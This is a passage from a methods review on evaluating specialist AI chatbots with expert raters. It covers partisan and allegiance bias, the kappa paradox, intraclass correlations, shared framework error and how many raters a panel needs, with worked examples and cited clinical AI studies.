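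### Experts who work for a side

Grant reviewers choose their fields, so a study of their decisions can't easily separate the effect of having a stake in a field from the effects of earlier training and taste. Forensic psychology allows a cleaner test. In American courts, the prosecution and the defence can each hire an expert to assess the same offender, and field studies had found that these experts' scores tended to favour the side that hired them. The lawyers might have influenced the experts, or picked experts who already agreed with them.

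Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran a study in which lawyers did not choose the experts. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) reports that they asked forensic professionals to review a case file and score the offender on two well-researched measures of risk. The professionals all believed the case was real and received the same information, except that some thought they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores, with differences of up to 0.85 of a standard deviation between the groups. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gap of that size would put about four-fifths of the prosecution's experts above the average expert for the defence.

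The experiment comes close to isolating the effect of having a stake. Both groups came from the same profession and used the same scales, so neither training nor self-selection explains the gap in their ratings. The result shows that experts' sense of whose side they are on can affect their ratings even when they use a standard scoring tool. It doesn't show what the experts were responding to, which might have been the hope of more work, loyalty to a client or an assumption about which result the client needed.

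To study what happens before an expert is hired, Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who practised where the death penalty was in force. They completed a questionnaire on their attitudes to capital punishment, scored from 1 (strongest opposition) to 9 (strongest support). They also said whether they would evaluate a defendant in a capital case for the prosecution, for the defence or for the court.

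Most of them, 140 people or 68 per cent, would work for the prosecution, the defence or the court in a capital case. Another 42 would take no capital cases, 6 would work only for the court, and 18 would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. Nobody would work for the prosecution but refuse the defence. The 18 who would work for the defence but not the prosecution had an average attitude score of 2.04, compared with 2.69 among those who refused all capital cases and 3.33 among those who would work for any of the three.

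Opponents of the death penalty were therefore more likely to stay away, or to work for one side only. The psychologists who remain available for capital cases are somewhat less opposed to it than their profession as a whole, though their average is still well towards the opposed end of the scale. The difference between those who would take some capital work and those who would take none was a modest 0.34 of a standard deviation. The survey also measured willingness to take cases, not which cases psychologists had accepted or declined.

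Neal did not measure whether these attitudes affected the psychologists' assessments, although she cites earlier studies in which examiners' attitudes to the death penalty influenced how they saw hypothetical prisoners on death row. Her own result concerns who takes part. If AI sceptics also stay away, a panel evaluating a chatbot will be more sympathetic to AI than the profession as a whole, even if every member scores honestly.

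Experts may not notice any of this in themselves. Acklin and Velasquez (2021), in *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment*, review surveys in which forensic evaluators saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves and trusted willpower and introspection to correct it. The paper also describes Hawaii's system, in which the court appoints three examiners to each case so that none works for either party. In one study of 50 such cases, all three examiners agreed on criminal responsibility in only 23. Court appointment removes one source of bias, but experts can still disagree for other reasons.

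### Researchers who favour one therapy

Psychotherapy researchers call their version of this problem allegiance. The lead researcher of a trial comparing two therapies has often developed one of them, trained in it or argued for it in print. Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999) looked at 29 comparisons of therapies and found a correlation of 0.85 between the researchers' allegiances and the results, which would make allegiance a better predictor of which therapy wins than almost any characteristic of the patients.

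Later work points to a smaller effect. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013) combined 30 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many trials) and found an average correlation of about 0.26. This corresponds to roughly 7 per cent of the variation in results, compared with about 72 per cent for the earlier figure. The smaller effect is still large enough to matter in a field where the differences between established therapies are often small.

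Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012) found in a meta-analysis that allegiance still predicted trial results after they had allowed for true differences in the therapies' effectiveness. They were testing whether the correlation arises because researchers come to favour the therapy that works better, which then wins the trials. If so, allegiance would be a consequence of the evidence and wouldn't distort it. To see why allowing for effectiveness tests this, suppose ten trials compare the same two therapies on similar patients. The true difference between the therapies should be about the same in all ten, so if supporters of each therapy keep finding that their own wins, the therapies' merits can't be the reason.

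The innocent explanation is probably incomplete, but the finding concerns trials more than ratings. A researcher can favour a therapy without scoring anyone generously, for example by giving its therapists better supervision or choosing a weak version of the rival treatment. For specialist AI, the closest parallel is a developer or a school that writes the test cases and chooses what the chatbot is compared with. Impartial raters would not correct a comparison that was already unfair when they received it.

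### What carries over to rating AI

None of these studies asked anyone to rate an AI system, so none measured B for people who do. Even its sign is uncertain, since therapists may see a successful chatbot as an advertisement for their method or as a rival for their patients. The forensic experiment applies best to raters who are paid by the developer and know which system is the developer's. Like the forensic experts, they have a client whose wishes are easy to guess, but they don't have an opposing party as those experts did.

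The effect of a constant bias depends on what the scores are for. If insiders add half a point to every chatbot that follows their method, the ranking of two such chatbots stays the same. But the half-point could decide a comparison with a chatbot that follows another method, or lift a system over a pass mark for release. Li's results are a good reason to use insiders to choose between two versions of one product, because her close reviewers did best at telling good work from bad. They are a weaker reason to rely on insiders alone to decide whether the product is good enough.

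The opposite tendencies in these studies could also cancel out in an average. Suppose an insider marks up every session that contains homework because she is enthusiastic about the method, and marks down clumsy sessions because she notices more faults. If the two effects are the same size, her average will match an outsider's, and a developer who compares only the averages may wrongly conclude that belonging to the school makes no difference.

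Li's approach offers a way to tell expertise from bias, if the developer has a measure of quality that comes from neither insiders nor outsiders. Suppose both groups score recorded sessions, and researchers know from later follow-up which sessions helped the patients. Outsiders give the helpful sessions an average of 3.5 and the unhelpful ones 3.0. Insiders give them 4.5 and 3.0. The gap is 1.5 points for insiders and 0.5 for outsiders, which suggests that the insiders have real expertise. If there are equal numbers of each kind of session, insiders also score half a point higher on average. That half-point is bias only if the outsiders' average is the right one, and researchers can't tell that from the scores alone, since outsiders have frameworks too.

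## What agreement between raters shows and what it misses

Many evaluations report how closely their raters agreed, which is easy to measure because it requires only the scores. Close agreement doesn't show that any of the raters measured quality well, although readers tend to take it as a sign that the scores are right. Wide disagreement is evidence of a problem, because it means that at least some raters didn't measure quality well.

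### Agreement beyond chance

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters gave the same label. Luck inflates it: two therapists who tossed coins to decide whether a chatbot's replies were acceptable would agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would agree if their judgements were unrelated, given how often each uses each label. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding up the results gives this figure.

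Suppose two therapists judge two sets of 100 replies. The first set contains about as many bad replies as good ones, while most replies in the second set are good.

| | Even set | Lopsided set |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 40 | 75 |
| Only the first therapist accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second therapist accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Both reject | 40 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.745 |
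| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the even set, each therapist accepts half of the replies. Expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. In the lopsided set, each accepts 85 per cent, which raises expected agreement to 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Kappa falls to 0.22, although the therapists still agree on 80 per cent of the replies.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. One remedy is the prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, which is twice the observed agreement minus one and comes to 0.60 for both sets. But the lower unadjusted kappa for the lopsided set does reflect a real problem. Of the 25 replies in that set that at least one therapist rejected, both rejected only five. That should worry a developer who wants the panel to catch bad replies, and neither the 80 per cent agreement nor the adjusted kappa would reveal it.

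The same effect appears in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), a German study in which an unusually large panel of ten physicians marked five AI models' answers to 200 exam-style questions as correct or incorrect. Across all pairs of physicians, agreement averaged 84.1 per cent and kappa averaged 0.612. The physicians agreed more often on the answers of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, than on those of the larger Gemma 3 27B (89.1 per cent against 82.9), but kappa was lower for the small model (0.618 against 0.656). Only 13.6 per cent of the small model's answers were correct, and two physicians who each marked that share correct at random would agree on 76.5 per cent of answers.

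In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025), which of two questions raters agreed on more depends on the statistic used. Three medical students rated each of 2,800 AI answers to patients' questions about a hospital stay. Pairs of students agreed 76.5 per cent of the time on whether an answer used the evidence in the patient's record, and 58.1 per cent of the time on whether it answered the question. But Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among multiple raters, was 0.222 for using the evidence and 0.347 for answering the question. The students had labelled 82.6 per cent of answers "yes" for evidence, so chance alone would produce most of their agreement on it.

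When nearly every item gets the same label, kappa can fall to zero or below even if the raters almost always agree. For *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two physicians checked the labels that a model had given to 80 health queries. Both found the label reasonable for 92 to 95 per cent of queries, depending on the type of label, but kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, report a kappa of −0.01 between clinicians who gave identical scores 97.05 per cent of the time. Kappa was this low because over 90 per cent of the items had received the same score. These kappas are weak evidence of whether the raters could tell good items from bad, because the raters saw hardly any bad ones.

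The paradox can also be wrongly blamed for a low kappa. In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) asked three physicians which of two simulated patients sounded more realistic in 41 conversations, with a tie as the third option. Fleiss' kappa was −0.06. Won and colleagues attributed this to the paradox and described the raw agreement as substantial, but in their figures, pairs of physicians agreed on only 29 to 42 per cent of the conversations. Two people choosing at random among three options would agree about a third of the time, so the low kappa describes these ratings fairly well.

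Won and colleagues also suggest that the physicians disagreed because some cases lay outside their specialties. One physician had called 22 of the 41 pairs comparable, mostly in unfamiliar areas. In the 19 conversations where this physician chose a side, agreement with each of the other two rose above 60 per cent. Agreement between the other two hardly changed, from 41.5 to 42.1 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from removing one physician's ties.

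Krippendorff's alpha extends the same idea to panels of any size, including panels where some ratings are missing:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Alpha can also count a large disagreement as worse than a small one. Philipp and colleagues had physicians rate each question as easy, medium or hard. They coded these ratings as 0, 1 and 2 and squared the difference between them, so a disagreement between easy and hard counted four times as much as one between easy and medium. Alpha was 0.208 for difficulty and averaged 0.598 for whether the answers were correct. The physicians had a reference answer in front of them when they judged correctness, which probably helped them agree. It would also have pushed them toward the same error if the reference was wrong.

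Readers should also check whom a rater is being compared with. In the German study, kappa averaged 0.612 between two physicians but 0.709 between one physician and the majority view of the other nine, because a majority smooths out individual quirks. An AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority of all ten. The proper comparison is with 0.709, which puts the judge about level with a physician, whereas comparing it with 0.612 would make it look better than one.

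### Why the ICC depends on what the panel rates

For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between the rated items. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. With the same panel scoring every item, the ICC for a single rater is

ICC(2,1) = item variance ÷ (item variance + error variance)

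The error variance includes differences in strictness between raters as well as their inconsistencies from one item to the next. For the average of k raters, the error shrinks:

ICC(2,k) = item variance ÷ (item variance + error variance ÷ k)

The item variance is in both formulas, so the ICC rises when the items differ more, even if the raters are no more careful. Suppose the therapists' error variance stays at 1. If they score chatbots ranging from incoherent to excellent, with an item variance of 4, one therapist's ICC is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80. If they score only competent chatbots, with an item variance of 0.25, the ICC is 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.20. A developer could raise the ICC by adding a few terrible chatbots to the test. This would make the panel look more reliable without making it any better at choosing between the two chatbots the developer might release.

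### The error that every rater shares

Even a perfect ICC would not show that the scores track quality. To see why, split each score into three parts:

score = quality + framework error + individual error

Quality is what the panel is supposed to measure. The framework error varies from item to item but is the same for every rater, like the extra points that therapists of the invented school give when a chatbot sets homework. The individual error is different for each rater and item. Suppose the three parts are unrelated to one another and have variances of 1, 0.5 and 1.5. (An extra 1.4 points for a random half of the sessions would give the framework error a variance of about 0.5.)

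The raters agree about both an item's quality and its framework error, so both go into the item variance. If the variances are 1 for quality, 0.5 for framework error and 1.5 for individual error, one rater's ICC is (1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 1.5) = 0.50. Averaging five raters cuts the individual error variance to 0.3 and raises the ICC to 1.5 ÷ 1.8 = 0.83, but the average score's correlation with quality is only 1 ÷ √1.8 = 0.75.

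| Number of raters | ICC of their average score | Correlation of that score with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.82 |

With unlimited raters from the same school, individual error averages out and the ICC reaches 1, but the correlation with quality rises only to 1 ÷ √1.5, or 0.82.

The scores alone can't show how large that error is, because panels with different amounts of it can have the same ICC. If the raters had no framework error and quality had a variance of 1.5, five raters would have an ICC of 0.83, and their average would correlate 0.91 with quality. If quality had a variance of 0.5 and the framework error a variance of 1, the ICC would also be 0.83, but the correlation would be 0.53.

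Efforts to improve agreement can make a panel worse. Suppose the school trains its five raters together before they start. The training cuts the variance of their individual errors from 1.5 to 0.5, but it also teaches them to put more weight on homework, which doubles the variance of the framework error to 1. The ICC of their average rating rises from 0.83 to 0.95, while its correlation with quality falls from 0.75 to 0.69.

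A low ICC is more informative than a high one. In this model, the correlation between scores and quality cannot exceed the square root of the ICC, so an average score with an ICC of 0.50 can correlate at most 0.71 with quality. A developer who finds low agreement therefore knows that the scores are a poor guide to individual items. High agreement removes that worry but leaves the framework error unmeasured.

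### Five specialists from one tradition

In the traditional Chinese medicine study by Xie and colleagues, all five specialists who scored the reports came from the tradition that the AI was imitating, so they could all share an error in its framework. The researchers chose 60 test cases from 349 real outpatient cases at 62 hospitals. Each of the 16 AI models wrote a report on every case. Sixty physicians from 47 hospitals each wrote reports on six cases, in their own specialty where possible, so every case also had six human reports.

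The specialists scored each report blind on nine aspects, from 1 to 5. They could consult the patient's original record and the treatment the patient had received. A higher score meant a closer match with "expert expectations and real-world clinical practice". The best model, DeepSeek-R1, beat the physicians by an average of 0.667 points.

Xie and colleagues report ICC(2,k) for the average of the five specialists' ratings. The last column below gives the figures for all reports as ICC(2,1), converted using the formulas above.

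| Aspect of the report | All reports | AI reports | Physicians' reports | One specialist, all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western diagnosis | 0.940 | 0.957 | 0.824 | 0.76 |
| Traditional diagnosis | 0.931 | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.73 |
| Medical advice | 0.904 | 0.926 | 0.766 | 0.65 |
| Dosage | 0.901 | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.65 |
| Treatment principle | 0.894 | 0.922 | 0.712 | 0.63 |
| Syndrome | 0.892 | 0.913 | 0.785 | 0.62 |
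| Ingredients | 0.876 | 0.908 | 0.667 | 0.59 |
| Prescription | 0.870 | 0.903 | 0.668 | 0.57 |
| Instructions for use | 0.748 | 0.645 | 0.643 | 0.37 |

The specialists seem to agree much better about AI reports than about physicians' reports, but this may be because the AI reports vary more in quality. Three of the four models built for traditional Chinese medicine were very poor. One of them, BianCang, gave the same diagnosis in 42 of the 60 cases, and another, HuatuoGPT-2, prescribed the same decoction in 32. Specialists would easily agree that such reports were bad. If the specialists' error variance was the same for both groups of reports, the gap in the ICC for prescriptions would require the standard deviation of quality to be about twice as large for the AI reports as for the physicians', which is believable with models like these in the set.

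The row for instructions on taking the medicine shows the effect of spread more directly. The ICC was about 0.64 for the AI reports and for the physicians' reports, but 0.748 for the two sets combined, although the specialists' judgements were the same. Several models had outscored the physicians by more than a point on this aspect, so scores varied more across the combined set of reports.

Despite these qualifications, the agreement is good evidence that the five specialists applied their tradition's standards consistently. It also suggests that five similar specialists would rank the reports in much the same way. Xie and colleagues chose ICC(2,k) because they considered the raters representative of a broader population of experts, but the statistic can't show whether they were.

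The agreement does not show that a patient would recover sooner with DeepSeek-R1's prescription than with a physician's. Some of the original records include follow-up visits, but none of those patients received the models' prescriptions. The high scores for medical advice are also hard to interpret because many models wrote longer and more detailed reports than physicians usually do. The specialists may have rewarded better advice, or they may all have liked reports that looked thorough.

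A second experiment in the study has the same limit. Seven junior physicians reviewed the cases before and after seeing DeepSeek's suggestions, and their average score rose by 0.836 points. The same five specialists scored the juniors' reports, so the experiment shows only that the suggestions moved those reports closer to what the panel wanted.

The researchers also had a stake in the results, because their own team built one of the 16 models, BenCao, and Xie declared having helped to develop it. BenCao beat the physicians' average in 46 of the 60 cases and did better than GPT-4o, the model the team had built it on, but it finished behind the strongest general models. That ranking would be surprising if the panel had strongly favoured BenCao. But the ICC can't rule out favouritism, because five raters who all favoured the same model would agree more closely.

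### How well practitioners agree about real patients

Scoring a written report is easier than diagnosing a patient. The writer has already chosen a syndrome and argued for it, so the specialist only has to judge how good the choice was. In the clinic, each practitioner must examine the patient, decide which signs matter and choose one syndrome from many.

Grant, Schnyer and colleagues (2013), in *Interrater Reliability of Chinese Medicine Diagnosis in People with Prediabetes*, had two practitioners use a validated questionnaire to assess 27 people, hoping it would make the diagnoses more consistent. The practitioners agreed on the primary diagnosis for 70 per cent of the patients, with a kappa of 0.56. The AI study's ICC for syndromes was much higher, at 0.892, but that figure is for an average of five specialists. For one specialist it falls to about 0.62. Much of the apparent gap comes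 from averaging, though the comparison is rough because kappa and the ICC are different statistics and the tasks differed.

Agreement can be higher on narrower tasks. In *Analysis of Agreement on Traditional Chinese Medical Diagnostics for Many Practitioners* (Lo, Cheng and colleagues, 2011), ten physicians examined the tongues of 15 patients, a standard part of diagnosis in the tradition, and their agreement reached an alpha of 0.73. But describing a tongue is only one step towards a diagnosis, and 15 patients is a small sample. *Visual Agreement Analyses of Traditional Chinese Medicine* (Lo, Chiang and colleagues, 2012), from the same hospital, notes that several earlier studies had found low agreement. It also argues that a single figure is not enough to judge a group of raters, and proposes a method for finding clusters of practitioners who think alike.

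The weakest results come from *Effects of Diagnostic Errors in Pattern Differentiation and Acupuncture Prescription*, which used simulated patients, so the researchers knew which pattern each was meant to have. The six practitioners agreed only slightly on the patterns and on where to place the needles. Most were no better than chance at identifying the right pattern, although they did better at naming the affected organ. All six worked as clinical consultants and five also taught postgraduates, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation.

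These studies suggest some caution even about fidelity. If practitioners often diagnose the same patient differently, a panel's approval of a written diagnosis may mean only that the diagnosis is reasonable given the recorded signs. Other practitioners who examined the patient might have recorded different signs. Better agreement in the clinic would strengthen the case that the tradition's categories are clear enough to use consistently, but it would not show that treatment based on them works.

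### When another expert's agreement adds evidence

Philosophers have studied the similar problem of how much a layperson's confidence should rise when more experts endorse a claim. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers someone who can't judge the subject and has to choose between experts who disagree. He argues that an additional expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert is at least partly independent of the others, so a thousand followers who would repeat whatever a guru said add no support to his opinion.

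The argument uses conditional probabilities. Suppose one therapist has approved a chatbot's reply. The value of a second therapist's approval depends on this ratio:

probability that the second approves, given that the first did and the reply is good ÷ probability that the second approves, given that the first did and the reply is bad

Suppose a reply is equally likely to be good or bad, and a therapist approves 80 per cent of good replies and 20 per cent of bad ones. The ratio of these rates is 4, so her approval raises the odds that the reply is good from even to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. Approval from a second therapist who is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If the second therapist instead approves whatever the first approves, her ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 80 per cent.

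Raters from one school usually fall between these cases. A colleague might have learned the same standards as the first therapist without ever seeing her scores. He might approve 95 per cent of the good replies she approves and, because the same features mislead them both, 80 per cent of the bad ones. The ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so his approval raises the probability that a reply is good only to 83 per cent. His agreement is much weaker evidence than that of the therapist who makes unrelated mistakes.

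Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle is true in general. He argues that the formal argument for the principle rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing, and he offers a qualified defence of counting. Some cases support him. For example, a family doctor may adopt a cardiologist's opinion without checking it, but if she chose that cardiologist because his past diagnoses had proved right, her deference is some evidence that he is reliable.

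Coady also finds some truth in Goldman's principle, drawing on economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people see what others have chosen and sensibly follow them, even when their own information favors a different choice. After the first few choices, more people can follow without adding any new information. A rating panel could start a cascade if its members saw one another's scores as they came in.

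Coady's reply matters less for a panel from a single school. The family doctor's deference is informative because she chose carefully among cardiologists with different records. A therapist may also have compared several schools before training at this one's institute, and if so, her choice is some evidence in the school's favour. But that evidence is about the school as a whole, and it doesn't get stronger each time she scores a session the way her teachers would.

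Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two kinds of independence. Experts may decide autonomously, without accepting a conclusion just because a colleague does, or they may bring different perspectives, with different skills and background knowledge. Ten identical experts who decide autonomously are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. Keeping raters apart therefore secures autonomy but doesn't add a second perspective to a panel drawn from one school of thought.

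Wright also shows that statistical independence does not by itself make a group's agreement more trustworthy. Suppose two pairs of experts each review the same 100 claims. The more independent pair jointly endorses 30 claims, of which 25 are true, so its agreement is right 83 per cent of the time. The more dependent pair jointly endorses 40. If 25 of those are true, its agreement is right only 63 per cent of the time, but if 35 are true, the figure is 88 per cent. The result depends on why the second pair agrees more often. In the three-part model, raters can resemble one another because they all recognise quality or because they share a framework error, and only the shared error is a problem.

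Wright argues that autonomous experts with different perspectives can challenge a conclusion from more directions, so the group is less likely to accept a false one. For this to work, the experts have to examine one another's reasons. Most panels for specialist AI never meet, so nobody asks the therapist why homework deserves an extra point, and a panel of five therapists from her school would be unlikely to ask even if it did meet.

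## How many raters a panel needs

Adding raters makes a panel's average score steadier but can't remove an error they all share. The number a panel needs depends on how well its raters agree and on what the developer wants to conclude from the scores.

### What averaging gains

Combining the two ICC formulas, for one rater and for the average of k raters, shows how reliability grows with the size of the panel. Write R and R_k for the two ICCs, V for the item variance and E for the error variance. The first formula gives E = V(1 − R) ÷ R. Putting this into the second, R_k = V ÷ (V + E ÷ k), makes V cancel out:

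R_k = kR ÷ (1 + (k − 1)R)

A developer can try out a few raters and then use the Spearman-Brown formula to calculate how reliable a larger panel would be. Charles Spearman and William Brown published the formula separately in 1910.

In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (Guo, Lai and colleagues, 2026), six senior UK diabetes specialists each answered 24 questions from patients about glucose monitor readings, and a chatbot built on GPT-5.1 answered all 144. Three of the specialists, never including its author, then rated each of the 288 answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being told who had written it. The chatbot averaged 4.37 and the specialists 3.58.

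For overall quality, one specialist's ratings had an ICC of 0.272. The Spearman-Brown formula gives 3 × 0.272 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.272) = 0.529 for the average of three, the figure Guo and colleagues report. The match confirms only the arithmetic, because both figures come from the same variance estimates. It doesn't show that a fourth specialist would have agreed with the other three as well as they agreed with each other.

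The formula can also give the number of raters needed to reach a target:

k = R_k(1 − R) ÷ (R(1 − R_k))

With a single-rater value of 0.27 and the common target of 0.8, k is 0.8 × 0.73 ÷ (0.27 × 0.2) = 10.8, so the panel needs 11 raters. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the single-rater value ran from 0.193 to 0.342, so the panel could need as many as 17 raters or as few as 8.

The table applies the formula to the diabetes study and to the five specialists in traditional Chinese medicine.

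| Judgement | One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Raters needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy, Guo and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 42 |
| Overall quality, Guo and colleagues | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 11 |
| Empathy, Guo and colleagues | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 9 |
| Instructions for use, Xie and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 7 |
| Western diagnosis, Xie and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 2 |

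Clinical accuracy would need 42 raters, though the specialists may have judged it as carefully as empathy. The chatbot's lead over the clinicians was about half as large on accuracy, so the answers probably differed less and gave the raters less to agree about. For overall quality among the clinicians' answers alone, single-rater reliability was only 0.045, so a panel would need 85 specialists to reach a reliability of 0.8. Much of the panel's agreement therefore seems to have been that the chatbot's answers were better than the clinicians', with little agreement on which clinician had answered well.

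### Which ICC a paper reports

Solving the formula for R gives R_k ÷ (k − (k − 1)R_k), so the lowest and highest five-specialist values from Xie and colleagues, 0.748 and 0.940, correspond to single-rater values of 0.37 and 0.76. If one paper reports 0.75 and another 0.37, readers may think the first had much better raters, although both figures could describe the same panel. A paper therefore has to say whether its ICC is for one rater or for an average, and how many raters were averaged.

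The verbal labels for these figures can add to the confusion. *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* reports agreement among three raters who judged AI answers about a rare disease of the nervous system. Agreement is "moderate to good" for a single rater (0.535 to 0.759) and at least "good" for the average of the three (0.775 to 0.904).

The number of raters in the formula must also be the number who scored each item. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, had 15 counselling experts rate 18 conversations between AI counsellors and simulated clients. They report an ICC for overall quality of 0.25 for one expert and 0.84 for the average of 15. But only 8 to 10 experts rated each conversation, and the formula gives about 0.75 for nine raters.

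### When raters are not interchangeable

The formula assumes that each new rater is as accurate as the existing ones and that the raters' errors are unrelated. Suppose three therapists score sessions with an item variance of 1, and each therapist has an error variance of 1. Their average has a reliability of 0.75, and the formula predicts 0.86 for six raters. But if the only other people available know the method less well and each have an error variance of 4, adding three of them lowers the reliability to 0.71.

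Adding raters also helps little when the existing ones show no agreement. The four physicians who rated health summaries for Narayanswamy and colleagues had an averaged ICC of 0.416 on possible harm and −0.088 on whether a summary's reasoning was justifiable. The formula gives an estimate of 23 physicians to reach 0.8 for harm but no usable estimate for justifiability, because the physicians' scores show no consistent difference between summaries that a larger panel could measure more precisely.

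Narayanswamy and colleagues attribute the negative value to each physician's own strict threshold for what counts as justifiable. But they used ICC(3,k), a form of the ICC that is normally unaffected by constant differences in strictness. Thresholds could explain the result only if they shifted from one summary to the next. The physicians may also have understood the question differently.

### Using a pilot to set the numbers

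The Spearman-Brown formula treats all error as one quantity and accounts only for the number of raters. Generalizability theory separates error by source, so a developer can also use it to choose the number of items. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI models as raters, describes the theory's two steps. A G-study estimates how much variance comes from each source, and a D-study uses those estimates to predict how dependable a proposed design would be.

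Imagine that five therapists from the invented school each score the same ten chatbot sessions in a pilot. The analysis finds three sources of variance:

- **Sessions, 0.6.** Some sessions get higher scores from everyone.
- **Therapists, 0.2.** Some therapists are stricter than others in every session.
- **Interaction, 0.8.** A therapist scores a particular session higher or lower than her usual strictness would predict. With one score from each therapist per session, this also includes careless slips.

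If the developer wants to know the chatbot's average score across all the sessions it might hold, the error variance of that average is

0.6 ÷ sessions + 0.2 ÷ therapists + 0.8 ÷ (sessions × therapists)

A budget of 200 ratings could pay for any of these designs:

| Therapists | Sessions | Error variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.110 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.059 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 25 | 0.053 | 0.23 |
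| 20 | 10 | 0.074 | 0.27 |

Eight therapists and 25 sessions give the smallest error, but five therapists do almost as well. With two therapists, most of the error comes from the chance that both happen to be strict or both lenient, and more sessions would hardly reduce it. Even with unlimited sessions, five therapists would leave a standard error of 0.2.

The panel size is different if the developer wants to score individual sessions, for example to find the ones that went badly. In the same pilot, one therapist's ICC is then 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.375, so each session needs seven therapists to reach 0.8.

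A constant bias such as strictness affects whether a chatbot reaches a pass mark, but it cancels out when a developer only compares two chatbots scored by the same therapists. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), the single-rater ICC for the overall score was 0.57, while correlations between pairs of raters on individual dimensions reached 0.92. The raters ranked consultations more consistently than they agreed on exact scores.

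Comparing two chatbots adds another source of error, because therapists may differ in how much they prefer one to the other. Only more therapists can reduce this error. The main analysis by Guo and colleagues allowed for differences in how strict the specialists were, but not in how much they liked the chatbot's answers. Their 95 per cent interval for the chatbot's lead, 0.69 to 0.87 points, is therefore probably too narrow as a prediction of what other diabetes specialists would think.

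A pilot can separate these sources only if several raters score the same items. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026), resident doctors acted as patients in video consultations with an AI system or a physician, then scored those consultations. A second resident repeated half of the 20 scenarios. The residents' rankings agreed closely on the total score from checklists written for each case (0.915 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but not at all on whether the doctor had addressed the patient's concerns (−0.063). Because the second resident held a new consultation, some of the disagreement may reflect differences in how the doctor or AI behaved.

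### More raters or more items

On a fixed budget, every extra rating of one item means one fewer rating for another. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lin and colleagues had favoured more items with a single label each, at least for training data, but it reaches a different conclusion for evaluation. Homan and colleagues simulated a pool of raters and two AI models, one of which matched the raters slightly better, and measured how much data a statistical test needed to identify the better model. For many common measures, even 5 to 10 responses per item were too few. On a fixed budget, as many as 100 responses per item could give more reproducible results than a smaller number.

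Homan and colleagues built on a simulator by Wein and colleagues that generated the responses to each item separately, as if new people rated every item. In practice, a harsh rater is usually harsh on every item, so her harshness doesn't average out as the number of items grows. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested the effect of tracking raters from item to item in a simulation. They used a dataset in which 123 people had each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. They drew many artificial samples from these ratings, either choosing raters anew for each conversation or keeping the same raters throughout.

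Tracking which rater gave each rating made the evidence weaker. With a budget of 1,000 ratings and a measure of average error, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100. In a second dataset, where the same people had rated batches of 20 social media comments, the best number per comment rose from 9 to 20, and the smallest sufficient budget rose from 500 ratings to 1,000. For accuracy, measured against the most common label, the smallest sufficient budget for the comments rose from 500 ratings to 2,500, but the best number of raters per comment stayed at one.

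The best balance therefore depends on the measure. Measures that compare the whole spread of opinion tended to need many raters, while those that reduce each item to a majority label often did better with more items. The exact numbers shouldn't be applied to expert panels. The raters were judging safety and toxicity, on which the public is divided, and the comments had only five raters each, so a simulated panel of 20 included the same few people several times. The point about harsh raters still applies to experts, probably more strongly, because a small panel usually scores every item.

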